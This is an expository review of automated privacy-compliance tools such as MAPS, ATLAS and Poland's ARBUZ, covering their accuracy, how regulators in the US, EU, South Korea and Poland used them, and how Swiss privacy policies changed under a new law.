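Researchers can build an answer key for a completeness check by having people look for each item. For contradictions, they would have to compare every pair of statements. For vague wording, they would first have to agree on how vague a statement must be to count as a problem. *Fighting the Fog* (2021), a study of disclosures under California law, notes that even legal experts often disagree about what vague statements mean.

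In *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) tried to separate this kind of disagreement from ordinary mistakes. Two law students independently answered 64 questions about the policies of each of 149 firms. In weekly meetings over ten weeks, the researchers traced disagreements to their causes, reworded confusing questions and corrected errors. Because a lawyer's honest answer is often "it depends", they kept the disagreements that came from the policies themselves.

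Marotta-Wurgler and Stein also gave the students the other documents that each policy incorporates, such as terms of use and cookie notices. Amazon, for example, explains its use of cookies in a separate notice. A tool that analyzes only the main policy can miss a contradiction between two documents, or wrongly flag one that an exception in another document resolves.

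## Comparing a policy with what the product does

Snapchat told users in its privacy policy, "We do not ask for, track, or access any location-specific information", while its Android app was sending location data to an analytics company. Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues recount in *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps* (2017) that the discrepancy surfaced only when a researcher examined how the app deleted data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then investigated. Analyzing the policy alone could not have revealed the problem, so researchers built software that also examines the app.

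### How MAPS works

Much the same research group later extended its 2017 software into the Mobile App Privacy System (MAPS). In April and May 2018, Zimmeck and colleagues ran MAPS on the free apps in Google's app store, at an average of about 2,000 apps an hour. It works in four steps:

1. It fetches the app and its policy. MAPS finds apps by following links from one store page to the next. It looks for policy links on the store page and inside the app, opens them in a browser and uses a classifier to discard pages that are not privacy policies in English.
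2. It inspects the code without running it, which programmers call static analysis. MAPS searches for calls to the Android functions that return personal data, such as the phone's number or last known location. A call counts only if the app also requests the permission it needs. Names in the code usually show whether the call comes from the developer's own code or from a third-party library, a ready-made component supplied by another company, such as an advertising network.
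3. It classifies the policy text. For each paragraph, classifiers trained on the APP-350 corpus identify the type of data, whether the developer or a third party obtains it, and whether the paragraph affirms or denies the practice.
4. It compares the results. If the app performs a practice that no paragraph discloses, MAPS flags a potential compliance issue.

MAPS is lenient towards developers in two ways. A general statement is enough to avoid a flag, so "Our app accesses your location data" covers GPS, Wi-Fi and cell-tower location. If an app has several policies, a disclosure in any of them counts.

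### Why silence counts as non-disclosure

MAPS treats a policy that denies a practice the same as one that doesn't mention it, since neither discloses the practice. This strongly affects the results because most policies didn't mention most of the practices studied.

US statutes have no clear default rule about what a policy's silence means, so Zimmeck and colleagues relied on the FTC's enforcement record. In its case against the social network Path, the FTC considered the company's policy incomplete because it listed several kinds of data that the app collected automatically, including IP addresses and browser types, but not the contact data at issue. The 2017 study treats silence about a practice as a statement that it does not occur, and cites the FTC's complaint against Snapchat. Path is the closer precedent for silence, because Snapchat had explicitly denied collecting location data.

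Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2017) warn in *Mobile App Privacy Compliance*, a conference poster on the earlier software, that their results depend strongly on this legal interpretation. If companies could lawfully leave a practice unmentioned, only explicit denials would conflict with what an app does, and many of the flags would disappear. An authority would have to settle this legal question before using such a tool, because making the tool more accurate would not answer it.

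### What MAPS found in 2018

MAPS successfully analysed 1,035,853 apps. Of these, 88.6% performed at least one of the practices, but 49.1% had no link to a privacy policy on the store page or in the code. MAPS found no English-language policy for 31% of the apps with a link, so it had a policy to classify for only about 35% of all the apps.

According to the code inspection, 15.3% of apps performed at least one practice involving location, and 12.1% had at least one potential compliance issue involving it. Both figures exclude apps whose links led to no usable policy, in case they had one in another language. Well over half of the remaining apps had no policy link, and for them any access to location counted as an issue. The 12.1% therefore includes both apps with no policy and apps whose policies omitted something.

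Third parties' practices were more common than developers' own, and so were the related issues. Zimmeck and colleagues suggest that some developers may not know what the libraries in their apps do. Recently updated apps were more likely to have a policy, but they also had more potential issues on average, because they performed more practices.

Missing privacy-policy links are probably much rarer now. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of 2,611 apps on the Spanish market, found links for all but four. But only 84% of the apps had a document that a language model classified as a privacy policy.

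### High accuracy, low precision

The 2017 study tested its software on 40 app-policy pairs. The results for the collection of location data were as follows.

| | Undisclosed collection | No undisclosed collection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises a flag | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Software raises no flag | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The software was right about 33 of the 40 pairs (83% accuracy) and missed nothing it should have flagged. But only 8 of its 15 flags were correct (53% precision). A program that never raised a flag would have been 80% accurate on the same pairs.

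The researchers then ran the software on 9,050 apps with policies and flagged 41% of them for undisclosed collection of location data. The test results make it possible to correct this figure:

estimated share of apps with an issue = (share of flags that are correct × share of apps with a flag) + (share of unflagged apps that have an issue × share of apps without a flag)

This gives 8/15 × 41% + 0 × 59%, or about 22%. Fifteen flags are too few for a precise correction, but Zimmeck and colleagues caution that their figure might be an overestimate.

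They later made a similar correction for MAPS, repeating it on 1,000 random resamples of the test data to measure the uncertainty. They found no evidence that MAPS overstated the number of issues on average, and some signs that it understated a few of them. But every test policy came from an app with more than 5 million installs, so resampling cannot show whether MAPS makes different errors on the far less popular apps that make up most of the store.

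### How the two kinds of error combine

A flag is reliably correct only if the software has analyzed both the app and the policy correctly. In the 2017 test, the code inspection was 80% accurate for location collection and the policy classifier was 88% accurate. Their measured combined accuracy was 83%, higher than the roughly 70% (0.80 × 0.88) expected if errors were independent and always mattered, because some errors don't affect the result. Misreading a policy makes no difference if the app never collects location data, nor does misjudging an app if its policy discloses the practice.

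Errors that lead to a flag do not cancel in this way. The next table shows some of MAPS's results on 100 test pairs, about a fifth of which the researchers could not fully check.

| Third-party practice | "App does this": share correct | "Policy doesn't disclose this": share correct | Flags: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to device ID | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Access to GPS location | 79% | 99% | 70% |
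| Access to e-mail address | 47% | 91% | 38% |
| Access to phone number | 50% | 97% | 29% |

For phone numbers, the last figure represents only 2 correct flags out of 7. Still, the table shows that most of the errors came from the code inspection, which often reported practices that the researchers did not observe when they ran the app. One cause is unreachable code, such as an unused function in a library. The classifiers were good at recognising when a policy did not disclose a practice.

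For the 26 practices with at least one real issue in the test set, MAPS's F1 score averaged 71%. This macro-average gives every practice equal weight, including two with perfect scores that had only one and two real issues.

Replacing the old classifiers with language models would not necessarily reduce false flags. The software raises a false flag whenever it misses a disclosure of something the app really does. The language models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* had an average recall of only about 71% on both first-party collection and third-party sharing, measured against the law students' labels. Policies often mention a practice more than once, so the models would miss fewer disclosures when judging whole policies, but finding out how many fewer would require separate testing.

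### Access to data does not prove that it left the phone

Suppose a weather app reads the phone's location, picks the nearest city from a list stored on the phone and sends nothing. MAPS would record access to location, because it treats data as compromised once a relevant call appears in the code. However, Zimmeck and colleagues acknowledge that a violation of COPPA, the US children's privacy law, requires evidence that data left the device. They propose using MAPS to select suspicious apps and then running those apps to see what they send.

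The researchers produced the answer key for the 71% score by running the test apps on a phone that logged calls to the relevant functions. A flag could therefore count as correct even if the data never left the phone, so the score does not measure transmission either.

Some tools start from even weaker evidence. In *PrivacyAssist*, Nguyen and Carminati (2026) used language models to compare the permissions users grant an app with the data practices its developer declares. They found full consistency in only 16% of 2,347 Android apps. But a permission shows only that an app could read certain data, so the other 84% did not necessarily collect undeclared data.

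### Recording what apps send

Other researchers run the app and record its network traffic, an approach called dynamic analysis. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) used it to check compliance with COPPA. According to Zimmeck and colleagues, this research showed that many Android apps track users through persistent device identifiers, which Google prohibits for advertising.

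*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) presents PoliCheck, which combines traffic analysis with the team's earlier tool, PolicyLint. PoliCheck compares both the type of data and the recipient, so a statement that the developer collects location data does not cover an advertising network that receives it. In a study of 13,796 Android apps, up to 42.4% misstated or omitted at least some of the data they sent. Bui and colleagues report that PurPliance, which also compares purposes, found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 apps. These percentages do not show a trend, because the studies used different apps and PurPliance also checks for mismatched purposes.

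The approach also works on other devices. *OVRseen* (2021) decrypted traffic from virtual-reality apps on a Quest 2 headset and compared it with the apps' policies. For websites, *PrivAudit* (2026) pairs a language model's scores for privacy policies with measurements of the cookies that sites set under six privacy configurations.

Traffic analysis can miss data that an app sends only in certain situations. In *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies*, Hashmi, Waheed and colleagues ran apps using a program that taps and swipes at random, but such a program may never log in or reach the relevant screen. They also had to exclude apps whose encrypted traffic they could not intercept, such as Twitter and Dropbox. Code inspection can miss practices in code that is deliberately obscured or that the app loads only while running. Hashmi and colleagues therefore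 counted a practice if either method detected it.

Across 5,240 versions of 268 apps, the researchers found that the compliance rate fell from 33.16% in 2011 to 10.76% in 2016. Missing policies make this trend less certain. The researchers could not obtain any from before 2012, and where the Internet Archive had no old copy of a policy, they used the 2019 version. They therefore compared the 2011 apps with later policies, which may have disclosed more than the policies users saw at the time.

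Recording an app's traffic gives better evidence of what the app does but doesn't help interpret its policy. *mopri* (2026), a framework for analysing mobile apps, describes the comparison as "highly prone to errors" because policies are complex and have no standard format that software can read.

### When the company wrote both records

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers who publish or update an app to fill in a privacy label, a short standardised summary of the data the app collects. In *ATLAS*, Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared these labels with the apps' privacy policies. They collected data on 354,725 iOS apps, of which 29.6% had both a label and a policy that their software could readily find. After setting aside the policies they had used to develop their classifiers, they compared the two documents for 61,596 apps.

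ATLAS estimates from the policy text whether an app collects each of the 32 types of data on Apple's form. It reports a possible discrepancy if the estimate differs from the app's privacy label, and ignores estimates with a probability between 25% and 75%. It found at least one possible discrepancy in 88.0% of the apps. In 85.7%, the policy disclosed some type of data that the label left out, while in 26.8% the label disclosed something that the policy left out.

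With 32 comparisons per app, even a low error rate can produce false discrepancies in many apps. The classifiers were 91.3% accurate on average in tests, and ignoring uncertain estimates should have reduced the errors. But if 3% of the 32 estimates were wrong, independently of one another, an app whose label and policy matched perfectly would have about a 62% chance of at least one false discrepancy. The 88.0% is therefore a poor guide to how many developers misreported something.

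Many real discrepancies may also be harmless. Jain and colleagues point out that one policy often covers several apps or a website, while each label describes a single app. They also note that Apple makes some disclosures optional. They consider omissions from policies more likely to indicate a legal problem than omissions from labels. According to its subtitle, the 2026 paper *Disclosure Divergence* compares policies with Google's equivalent of these labels, and its results are similarly hard to interpret.

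Comparing labels with traffic gives a different result. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 study that ran 1,687 iOS apps and found that 276 (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. In the Spanish study, Google's labels also appeared broadly consistent with the apps' observed behaviour. Recorded traffic might reveal a practice that a developer has left out of both the policy and the label, which ATLAS cannot detect.

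### Asking companies what they hold

Californians can ask a company covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act for the personal information it has collected about them. In *Lessons in VCR Repair*, Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023) used this right to compare three records of an app's data practices: its network traffic, its privacy policy and its developer's answer to such a request.

The researchers chose 109 popular Android apps whose policies mentioned the act. A tester in California used each app for 15 to 20 minutes under a fictitious identity, on a phone with a modified version of Android that logged all network traffic, including encrypted transmissions. Because the researchers had chosen the names, addresses and phone numbers and knew the phones' identifiers, they could search the traffic for exact values. The testers then sent their requests.

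Of the 68 developers that sent specific data, only nine disclosed everything the researchers had seen their apps collect. Eight other developers replied that they held no data about the tester, but seven of their apps had collected at least the phone's advertising identifier, and one of the seven had also collected precise GPS coordinates. The next table compares the records for the 80 apps whose developers answered the request, including the eight that claimed to hold no data and three that only referred the tester to the account profile.

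| Type of data | Apps that collected it | Policies that disclosed it | Answers that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 75 | 74 | 22 |
| Location | 38 | 36 | 6 |
| Sensor readings | 22 | 15 | 0 |

The policies did much better than the answers, partly because they are so general. All 109 policies listed identifiers among the data the company collected, but Samarin and colleagues doubt that users learn much from such a broad category. An answer that lists the data held about one person is much easier to prove incomplete.

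A company may give an incomplete answer without meaning to hide anything, because it may not know about all the data its app collects. Every app that collected sensor readings without disclosing them in the answer sent them to third parties, and in most cases the developer's own servers received none. Samarin and colleagues still counted such data as collected by the developer, because Californian law holds developers responsible for what libraries collect through their apps.

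### Evidence that the company did not write

All these comparisons need a second record to set beside the policy, and its value depends on who produced it.

| Second record | Who produces it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy label | The developer | Conflicting statements | Anything omitted from both documents |
| Answer to an access request | The developer | What the company admits to holding about one person | Anything the company omits or does not know |
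| App code | The developer, though not as a description for the public | Which data the app can read | Practices in obscured code, whether the code runs and whether data leaves the phone |
| Network traffic | The researchers | Which data left the phone, and for which server | Functions nobody triggered, and everything that happens after the data arrive |

App code is an unusual case because developers write it to make the app work, not to describe the app, although they can obscure it to make it harder to inspect. Network traffic is the most independent of the four because the researchers choose the phone, the identity and the moment of the test. Traffic revealed that the seven companies' claims to hold no data did not match what their apps had collected.

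This evidence was available because companies distribute their apps to the public. Researchers can install the same copy as any customer, then inspect it and run it repeatedly without asking permission. They also need good tools. Pan and colleagues attribute the field's focus on mobile apps to the mature software for analysing them. According to the 2017 study, Apple's apps would probably be harder to examine because they are difficult to convert back into readable code.

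Network traffic can show that a phone sent its location to an advertising network, but not how long the network keeps the location on its servers, which employees can see it, or whether anyone deletes it on request. No tool described here can check a promise about retention or internal access without the company's cooperation. Many commitments in AI safety frameworks, including those on the security of model weights, also concern internal practices.

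## What regulators did with the tools

At least three authorities worked with the researchers behind MAPS, software that compares Android apps' code with their privacy policies. No documented enforcement case resulted from this work. Authorities continued to check policies by hand, and some adopted other kinds of software.

### California's partnership with researchers

In October 2016 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, launched an online form for reporting violations of the California Online Privacy Protection Act. Her office also announced that it would develop a tool with the Usable Privacy Policy Project at Carnegie Mellon University (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2016). The tool would check apps' privacy policies against the data the apps collected and shared.

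The form and the tool complemented each other. According to ZwillGen's *Reviewed Your Privacy Policy Lately* (2016), consumers could use the form to report that a policy was missing, hard to find or incomplete, that the company had not announced significant changes, or that it did not follow its own policy. A user can easily see that an app has no policy but rarely notices when it sends data to an advertising network, which is the kind of violation the tool was meant to find.

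The office already knew that many apps fell short because it had commissioned a study from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The study found that only 70% of the top health and fitness apps had a privacy policy. Only 54% of sleep-aid apps linked to one from their app-store page. The office could also seek penalties, which Mondaq put at up to $2,500 per violation, counted for each copy of a non-compliant app. At that rate, 10,000 copies could in theory cost a developer $25 million.

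In 2017 Zimmeck and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that they were collaborating with three regulatory agencies, but did not name them. In slides from that July, they identified two of the agencies as the California attorney general's office and the FTC, and called the third "another regulator". Neither document describes what the agencies did with the results. It is unclear whether California ever received a finished tool.

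The state's later privacy cases have other documented origins. By November 2025 the attorney general had brought six enforcement actions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. According to the office's press releases, including the California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), two of them came from investigative sweeps, in which the office examines many companies for the same problem. The case against the retailer Sephora came from a sweep of companies that appeared to ignore a browser signal for opting out of the sale of data. The case against Sling TV came from a sweep of streaming services and concerned an opt-out that was confusing and hard to find. None of the releases mentions software that reads policies, although a press release need not explain how an investigation began.

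One case under other laws did involve false statements in a privacy policy. Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, claimed that its security measures "meet or exceed" legal requirements. In December 2021 a hacker entered its network with the login of an employee who had left years earlier, and stole data on millions of students. The California Attorney General investigated and concluded that the claim was false. In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay three states a total of $5.1 million. Software that analyzed the policy before the breach would have found nothing in it to suggest that the claim was false.

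### The FTC's nine children's apps

The best-documented pilot was with the FTC. Zimmeck and colleagues gave agency staff a web interface for filtering MAPS's results, for example by app-store category. Together they looked for potential violations of COPPA, the US children's privacy law, and narrowed the results to nine popular apps in Google's Designed for Families programme. Developers in that programme affirm to Google that their apps comply with COPPA.

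MAPS detected 60 data practices in the code of the nine apps. The researchers checked them by hand and found 47 correct and 10 false, but could not settle the other three. Precision was 82% without those three, and would be between 78% and 83% with them, depending on how many were correct. The researchers found no practice that MAPS had missed. These figures are better than MAPS's average in its larger test, but they cover only nine apps that the researchers and officials had selected.

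The 47 correct findings identified practices, not violations. Legal experts separately read the nine policies and agreed with the software's analysis of them. In one obvious mismatch, the policy consisted of a single line stating that the app did not collect or disclose personal information, but third-party code in the app accessed cookies, device IDs and mobile-carrier identifiers.

Even this did not establish a COPPA violation, because MAPS cannot show that data left the phone. Zimmeck and colleagues do not report that anyone recorded the nine apps' traffic to check, and they mention no resulting case.

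A large European manufacturer of electronic devices also tried MAPS, to find potential GDPR problems in its own apps. The company had acquired one of these apps and could no longer reach its original developers. Its compliance team checked every flag by hand, and anecdotal evidence suggested that the tool made the review faster. A flag is more useful to a company than to a regulator, because the company can correct its policy or its app without proving anything to a court.

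### Sweeps by people

The Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a group of privacy authorities from different countries, organises sweeps in which its members check many services at once. In one sweep, 26 agencies examined 1,211 apps in a week, or about 47 apps per agency. Zimmeck and colleagues cited this sweep to argue that the approach is inefficient. At that pace, the agencies would have needed more than 16 years to cover the roughly one million apps that MAPS processed in 512 hours, about three weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates MAPS's advantage, since its flags still need checking and it tests only a fixed list of practices.

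European authorities are now checking the same duties that completeness-checking tools cover. On 19 March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, launched a coordinated action on Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities are taking part. They contact organisations in various sectors, either to enforce the rules or to gather facts, and may follow up on what they learn. They planned to compare their findings in the second half of the year and then draft a joint report.

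The Board's announcement does not mention software for reading policies, but it does not prescribe a method either, so national authorities may still use some. Researchers have been building tools to check policies against these articles since the GDPR took effect, and this action would have been an obvious occasion to use them.

By February 2025, European authorities had issued €252 million in GDPR fines for failures to inform people, according to Statista figures cited in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations*. These fines often covered other violations too, so the total does not show how many cases began with somebody reading a policy.

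### South Korea's yearly evaluation

South Korea's government now regularly reviews privacy policies. An amendment in force since September 2023 lets the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) evaluate policies and recommend improvements, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains in *개인정보보호위원회 2024년도 개인정보 처리방침 평가 분야 및 평가 대상 선정* (2024). The law sets three criteria: whether a policy properly covers the required items, is easy to understand, and is easy to find.

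The commission gave its reasons in a press release, *개인정보위, 2024년도 개인정보 처리방침 평가계획 확정* (2024). Critics had complained that policies were hard to understand and merely listed text. Only 34.9% of the country's internet users checked them. For the first evaluation, the commission chose 49 companies in seven fields, including big tech, online shopping, hospitals and video streaming.

In 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator evaluated the privacy policies of 50 services in seven fields, including connected cars, smart homes and generative AI. OpenAI and DeepSeek were among the companies selected, according to MLex's *OpenAI, DeepSeek among businesses to face privacy-policy review in South Korea* (2025). A committee of experts judged whether the policies covered the required items, while a panel of 100 members of the public judged how easy they were to read and find. The panel could therefore catch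 problems that a text-reading tool would miss. For instance, some apps made users log in or go through at least three steps to reach the policy.

Digital Today reported that the average score rose from 57.9 in 2024 to 71 in 2025. The commission's secretary general said the evaluation confirmed that companies' efforts to improve their policies were gradually spreading. The averages are weak evidence of this, because the commission evaluated different fields in the two years. Carmakers may write better policies than hospitals or streaming services. To measure improvement, the commission would have to score the same companies twice. It may be able to do so on a small scale, since companies it advises to improve face another evaluation the following year.

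The 2025 evaluation also produced a lower figure: the purposes, types of data and retention periods that services disclosed to people during use matched those in their policies only 53% of the time. As Digital Today describes it, the commission compared two sets of statements by the same company, one in the policy and one in the service itself, so the figure doesn't show whether either set was true of what the service did with data. Software could help with a comparison like this, because both sides are text and the three items are well defined.

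Companies have some reason to take part seriously, since high scores can earn them reduced fines. On 4 March 2026 the commission also issued recommendations to generative AI companies, after finding that they described the data involved vaguely and explained the legal grounds unclearly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued recommendations to rectify shortcomings in generative AI* (2026), the commission asked for more specific information on how the companies may use people's input to train AI, how long they keep it and how users can opt out. Expert judgement is enough for an evaluation that ends in recommendations, because such an evaluation does not need evidence that would stand up in court.

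### Tools that record what websites do

Some authorities have built automated tools for their own inspections. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, launched its Website Evidence Collector in January 2021. An inspector configures the search, and the tool records a website's cookies and its requests to third parties (IAPP, *EDPS rolls out privacy evidence collector tool*, 2021). Data protection authorities in Britain and the Netherlands also use automated checks of websites' cookies.

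These tools produce evidence close to proof. Suppose a website may set advertising cookies only after a visitor agrees. If the site sets one before the visitor clicks anything, the tool's log records the breach directly, and the company can repeat the test to check it. An official might still have to show that the cookie was for advertising, but doesn't have to interpret the company's policy first.

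California's regulators also appear to be paying more attention to whether privacy controls work. In February 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency appointed its first chief privacy auditor and set up an audits division. *CalPrivacy Update* (National Law Review, 2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes this as part of a shift from evaluating policies to examining systems. In one recent settlement, the attorney general obtained $2.75 million from a media company whose opt-outs did not take effect across all its services. In another, over cookies and failed opt-outs, the privacy agency required tests at least every three months.

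The law firm sells compliance reviews, so it has an interest in making the change look dramatic. But the attorney general's accounts of earlier cases are similar. The mobile game maker Jam City paid $1.4 million after the state found that none of its 21 apps offered an opt-out that complied with the law. An official can establish that by opening the apps and trying to opt out.

### Poland's detector of unfair contract terms

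The clearest example of an authority adopting a text-reading tool comes from consumer law. In 2021 Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection (UOKiK) held a competition for software to screen standard consumer contracts for unlawful clauses. According to the law firm Gessel, UOKiK hoped to become more proactive. Poland's National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) won with a system called ARBUZ. It developed the system during 2022 for 1.45 million złoty, according to its article *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*. That is less than 1% of UOKiK's spending in 2025.

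UOKiK has used ARBUZ since early 2023. A program searches the internet for contract templates and terms of service, and ARBUZ flags suspicious clauses, drawing partly on a register of clauses already classified as abusive. Officials then decide whether to act. OPI PIB reports that this lets them examine contracts before any consumer complains, and that the European Commission is considering wider use of the system.

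The effect on enforcement is less clear. Chambers, a legal publisher, noted no significant increase in cases about abusive clauses, though some might still have been pending. In its report on 2025, UOKiK counts 530 consumer-protection decisions and 7.1 million złoty in penalties over abusive clauses, out of 1.15 billion złoty in penalties overall. These figures do not show how many cases began with a flag from ARBUZ. The tool may have saved staff time without leading to more cases, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of that either.

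ARBUZ has an advantage over privacy-policy tools. In consumer law, the wording of a clause can itself be the violation, and the register supplies examples of prohibited wording. Chambers also describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a clause can be invalid solely because it is equivalent to a registered one. A good match therefore gives an official much of the legal argument. A privacy-policy sentence such as "We share your location with partners" is not unlawful in itself, and whether it reveals a problem depends on the rest of the policy, the applicable law and what the company does.

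*Deploying AI-based tools* (Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran, 2025), a UN webinar presentation by two of UOKiK's lawyers, is a rare account of running such a tool from inside an authority. The lawyers reported that the office had to outsource the development of ARBUZ, that people have to train and supervise the tool continuously, and that keeping it running and up to date takes significant time and effort. They advised having someone with relevant professional knowledge verify the results.

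The same office then turned to "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate consumers. Its staff analysed more than 300 websites to find common examples and collect data for training a new AI tool. They also examined the source code of 100 sites, but Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran explained that it was hard to tell from the code whether a message such as "18 users have purchased this product" was true. When the team tested a GPT chatbot on text and images, people had to correct its mistaken observations.

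### Do authorities prefer recordings to text?

The next table compares the automated tools.

| Tool | Authority | What it examines | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS and its 2017 predecessor | FTC, California attorney general and at least one other | App code and privacy policies | Pilots and collaborations, with no known case |
| Website Evidence Collector | European Data Protection Supervisor | Cookies and third-party requests | Launched for inspections in 2021 |
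| Automated cookie checks | British and Dutch data protection authorities | Cookies | Checks of websites |
| ARBUZ | UOKiK | Contract terms | Screening since 2023, with officials deciding |
| AI Personal Information Infringement Assessment System | PIPC | Draft laws | Review of government drafts since 2022 |

For privacy, authorities seem to adopt tools that record conduct more readily than tools that read policies. But ARBUZ shows that they have no general objection to software that reads legal text, and so does an AI system used by South Korea's commission. When government agencies draft or amend laws, the commission has to review them for privacy risks, and it has used the system in this work since July 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Holds Meeting to Improve AI Personal Data Infringement*.

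The adopted tools all produce output close to what the authority needs for its next step. A cookie log can document a breach, and a match with the register can support a finding that a clause is invalid. The Korean system helps staff write recommendations that they already had a duty to consider. MAPS gave the FTC a list of apps that it still had to investigate by other means. This pattern rests on only five entries, so it is suggestive at best, and authorities may use other tools without announcing them.

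### Why the pilots led to no known cases

The agencies that tried the privacy-policy tools have not published a detailed account of why the work stopped or what happened to it, so any explanation rests on indirect evidence.

Lack of staff is a plausible obstacle. Zimmeck and colleagues described regulators as overwhelmed and lacking the resources for systematic enforcement. In the 2018 study, MAPS found an average of 2.89 potential compliance issues per app, or about three million across the app store. No authority could investigate even a small fraction of these. However, staff shortages are also the main reason to want such a tool, and the FTC pilot showed that officials could filter the results down to nine apps. Those nine apps produced no known case, and the volume of flags cannot explain why.

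The need for proof explains the FTC pilot better. Researchers already had tools that could have supplied the missing evidence of transmission by recording traffic. Proof is also a problem for tools that only read text. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), a paper on detecting unfair clauses in terms of service, points out that after software flags a clause, a consumer-protection body still has to construct a legal argument, and a court may find the clause fair. The software saves time finding clauses, but most of the work on a case may come afterwards.

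Disagreement about the law makes that work harder. In their 2017 slides, Zimmeck and colleagues listed questions that their software could not answer, including whether a device identifier counts as personally identifiable information and whether an app "collects" data when it reads them on the phone or only when it sends them to a server. They also warned that not every inconsistency violates privacy law. They made the system customisable so that each agency could apply its own interpretation, but an agency that had not settled on one could not use that feature. If it brought a case anyway, the company could contest the interpretation as well as the facts.

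Many authorities have also traditionally set their priorities by what others bring to them. Zimmeck and colleagues recount that in the Snapchat case, an advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took up a researcher's findings before the FTC investigated. Unlike a software flag, a complaint comes with someone who says they were harmed or misled. But this explanation has limits too, because California's attorney general chooses the sector or problem for each sweep, and UOKiK bought ARBUZ precisely to depend less on complaints. In January 2026 the California Attorney General started a sweep on personalised pricing by sending letters to retailers, grocers and hotels, asking how they used customers' data and what they disclosed about it. The office can demand information that no public document contains.

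The last explanation is that research software seldom becomes a product that an authority can rely on. An authority needs someone to repair the tool when app stores, websites or laws change, but a university group can publish its results and move on. In 2017, Zimmeck and colleagues listed a sustainable way to fund regular privacy sweeps as an unsolved problem. UOKiK's experience suggests that a tool needs considerable upkeep even when an authority has paid for its own.

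*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* offers some evidence of how much research software remains usable. Aryal and colleagues collected 97 conference papers, which proposed 27 tools. Only six of the tools met the researchers' conditions, which included running on a laptop.

The paper does not give the reason for each exclusion, so the other 21 tools were not necessarily broken or abandoned. Some may have needed a more powerful computer, which an authority could buy, or accepted only a different kind of input. MAPS ran on a cluster of computers, so a laptop test would be a poor measure of its value to the FTC. The count of six successes also overstates readiness, since the researchers needed workarounds to install some of those tools. Beyond a working tool, an authority would need documentation, security updates and a supplier who answers when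 a company's lawyers ask how the software reached its result.

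## How policies change when their contents are regulated and checked

When the law lists what a privacy policy must contain, companies change what they write, even if few of them ever face an enforcement case. But a company can add "You have the right to have your data deleted" to its policy in a minute, without doing the much longer work of building a system that finds and deletes a customer's data.

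### Switzerland's new law

Switzerland's revised Federal Act on Data Protection, which took effect in September 2023, brought Swiss law closer to the GDPR. It gives people the same rights, such as erasure and data portability, but unlike the GDPR it doesn't require privacy policies to mention those rights. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, 2026) examined how privacy policies changed when the law changed.

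The study covered 35,473 websites, each visited in late August 2023 and again in early October. Of these, 20,477 were Swiss websites that did not appear in popularity rankings for any EU country, and 9,093 were Swiss websites that did. The remaining 5,903, from Germany, Austria, France and Italy, served as a comparison group because the law that applied to them had not changed.

A lawyer, a law student and a privacy engineer wrote yes-or-no questions about seven disclosures. They left out retention periods because these don't fit a yes-or-no answer. They also dropped a question about data protection officers because policies used inconsistent terms. Agreement on the remaining questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each policy in its original language and answered all the questions at once. The questions were in English and came with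 examples.

On 120 test policies, 30 each in German, French, Italian and English, the model's F1 score was above 0.90 for six of the seven disclosures. It was only 0.63 for automated decision-making, which 15 policies mentioned. Before computing the scores, the lawyer reviewed every disagreement between the model and the human labels and corrected 21 labelling errors. The corrections raised F1 by only 0.02 on average. The review slightly favours the model, because nobody looked for errors that the model and the human reader had both made.

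The table shows the share of policies with each disclosure on the Swiss websites without an EU ranking.

| Disclosure | Must a Swiss policy include it? | August | October | Change relative to EU websites, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's identity and contact details | Yes | 73.0% | 76.9% | +2.0 |
| Purposes of processing | Yes | 98.7% | 98.9% | −0.1 |
| Automated decision-making | If it takes place | 16.4% | 18.7% | +1.6 |
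| Rights of access and correction | No | 74.6% | 77.3% | +1.9 |
| Right to erasure | No | 76.8% | 79.3% | +2.0 |
| Right to data portability | No | 46.4% | 53.2% | +4.8 |
| Right to complain to an authority | No | 44.0% | 50.2% | +4.2 |

The last column covers only websites that had a policy in both months, and subtracts the change on EU websites from the change on Swiss ones. All the differences except the one for purposes are statistically significant. The raw increases are mostly larger, partly because they include websites that had no detectable policy in August. The share of these Swiss websites with a policy rose from 34% to 40%, and the median policy grew from 1,818 words to 2,125. The median policy on EU websites grew by 14 words.

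The two largest increases were in rights that Swiss law does not require policies to mention. Companies therefore added more than Swiss law required, and many seem to have adopted text written for the GDPR. Nenadic and colleagues consider this consistent with a "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, but not direct evidence of one.

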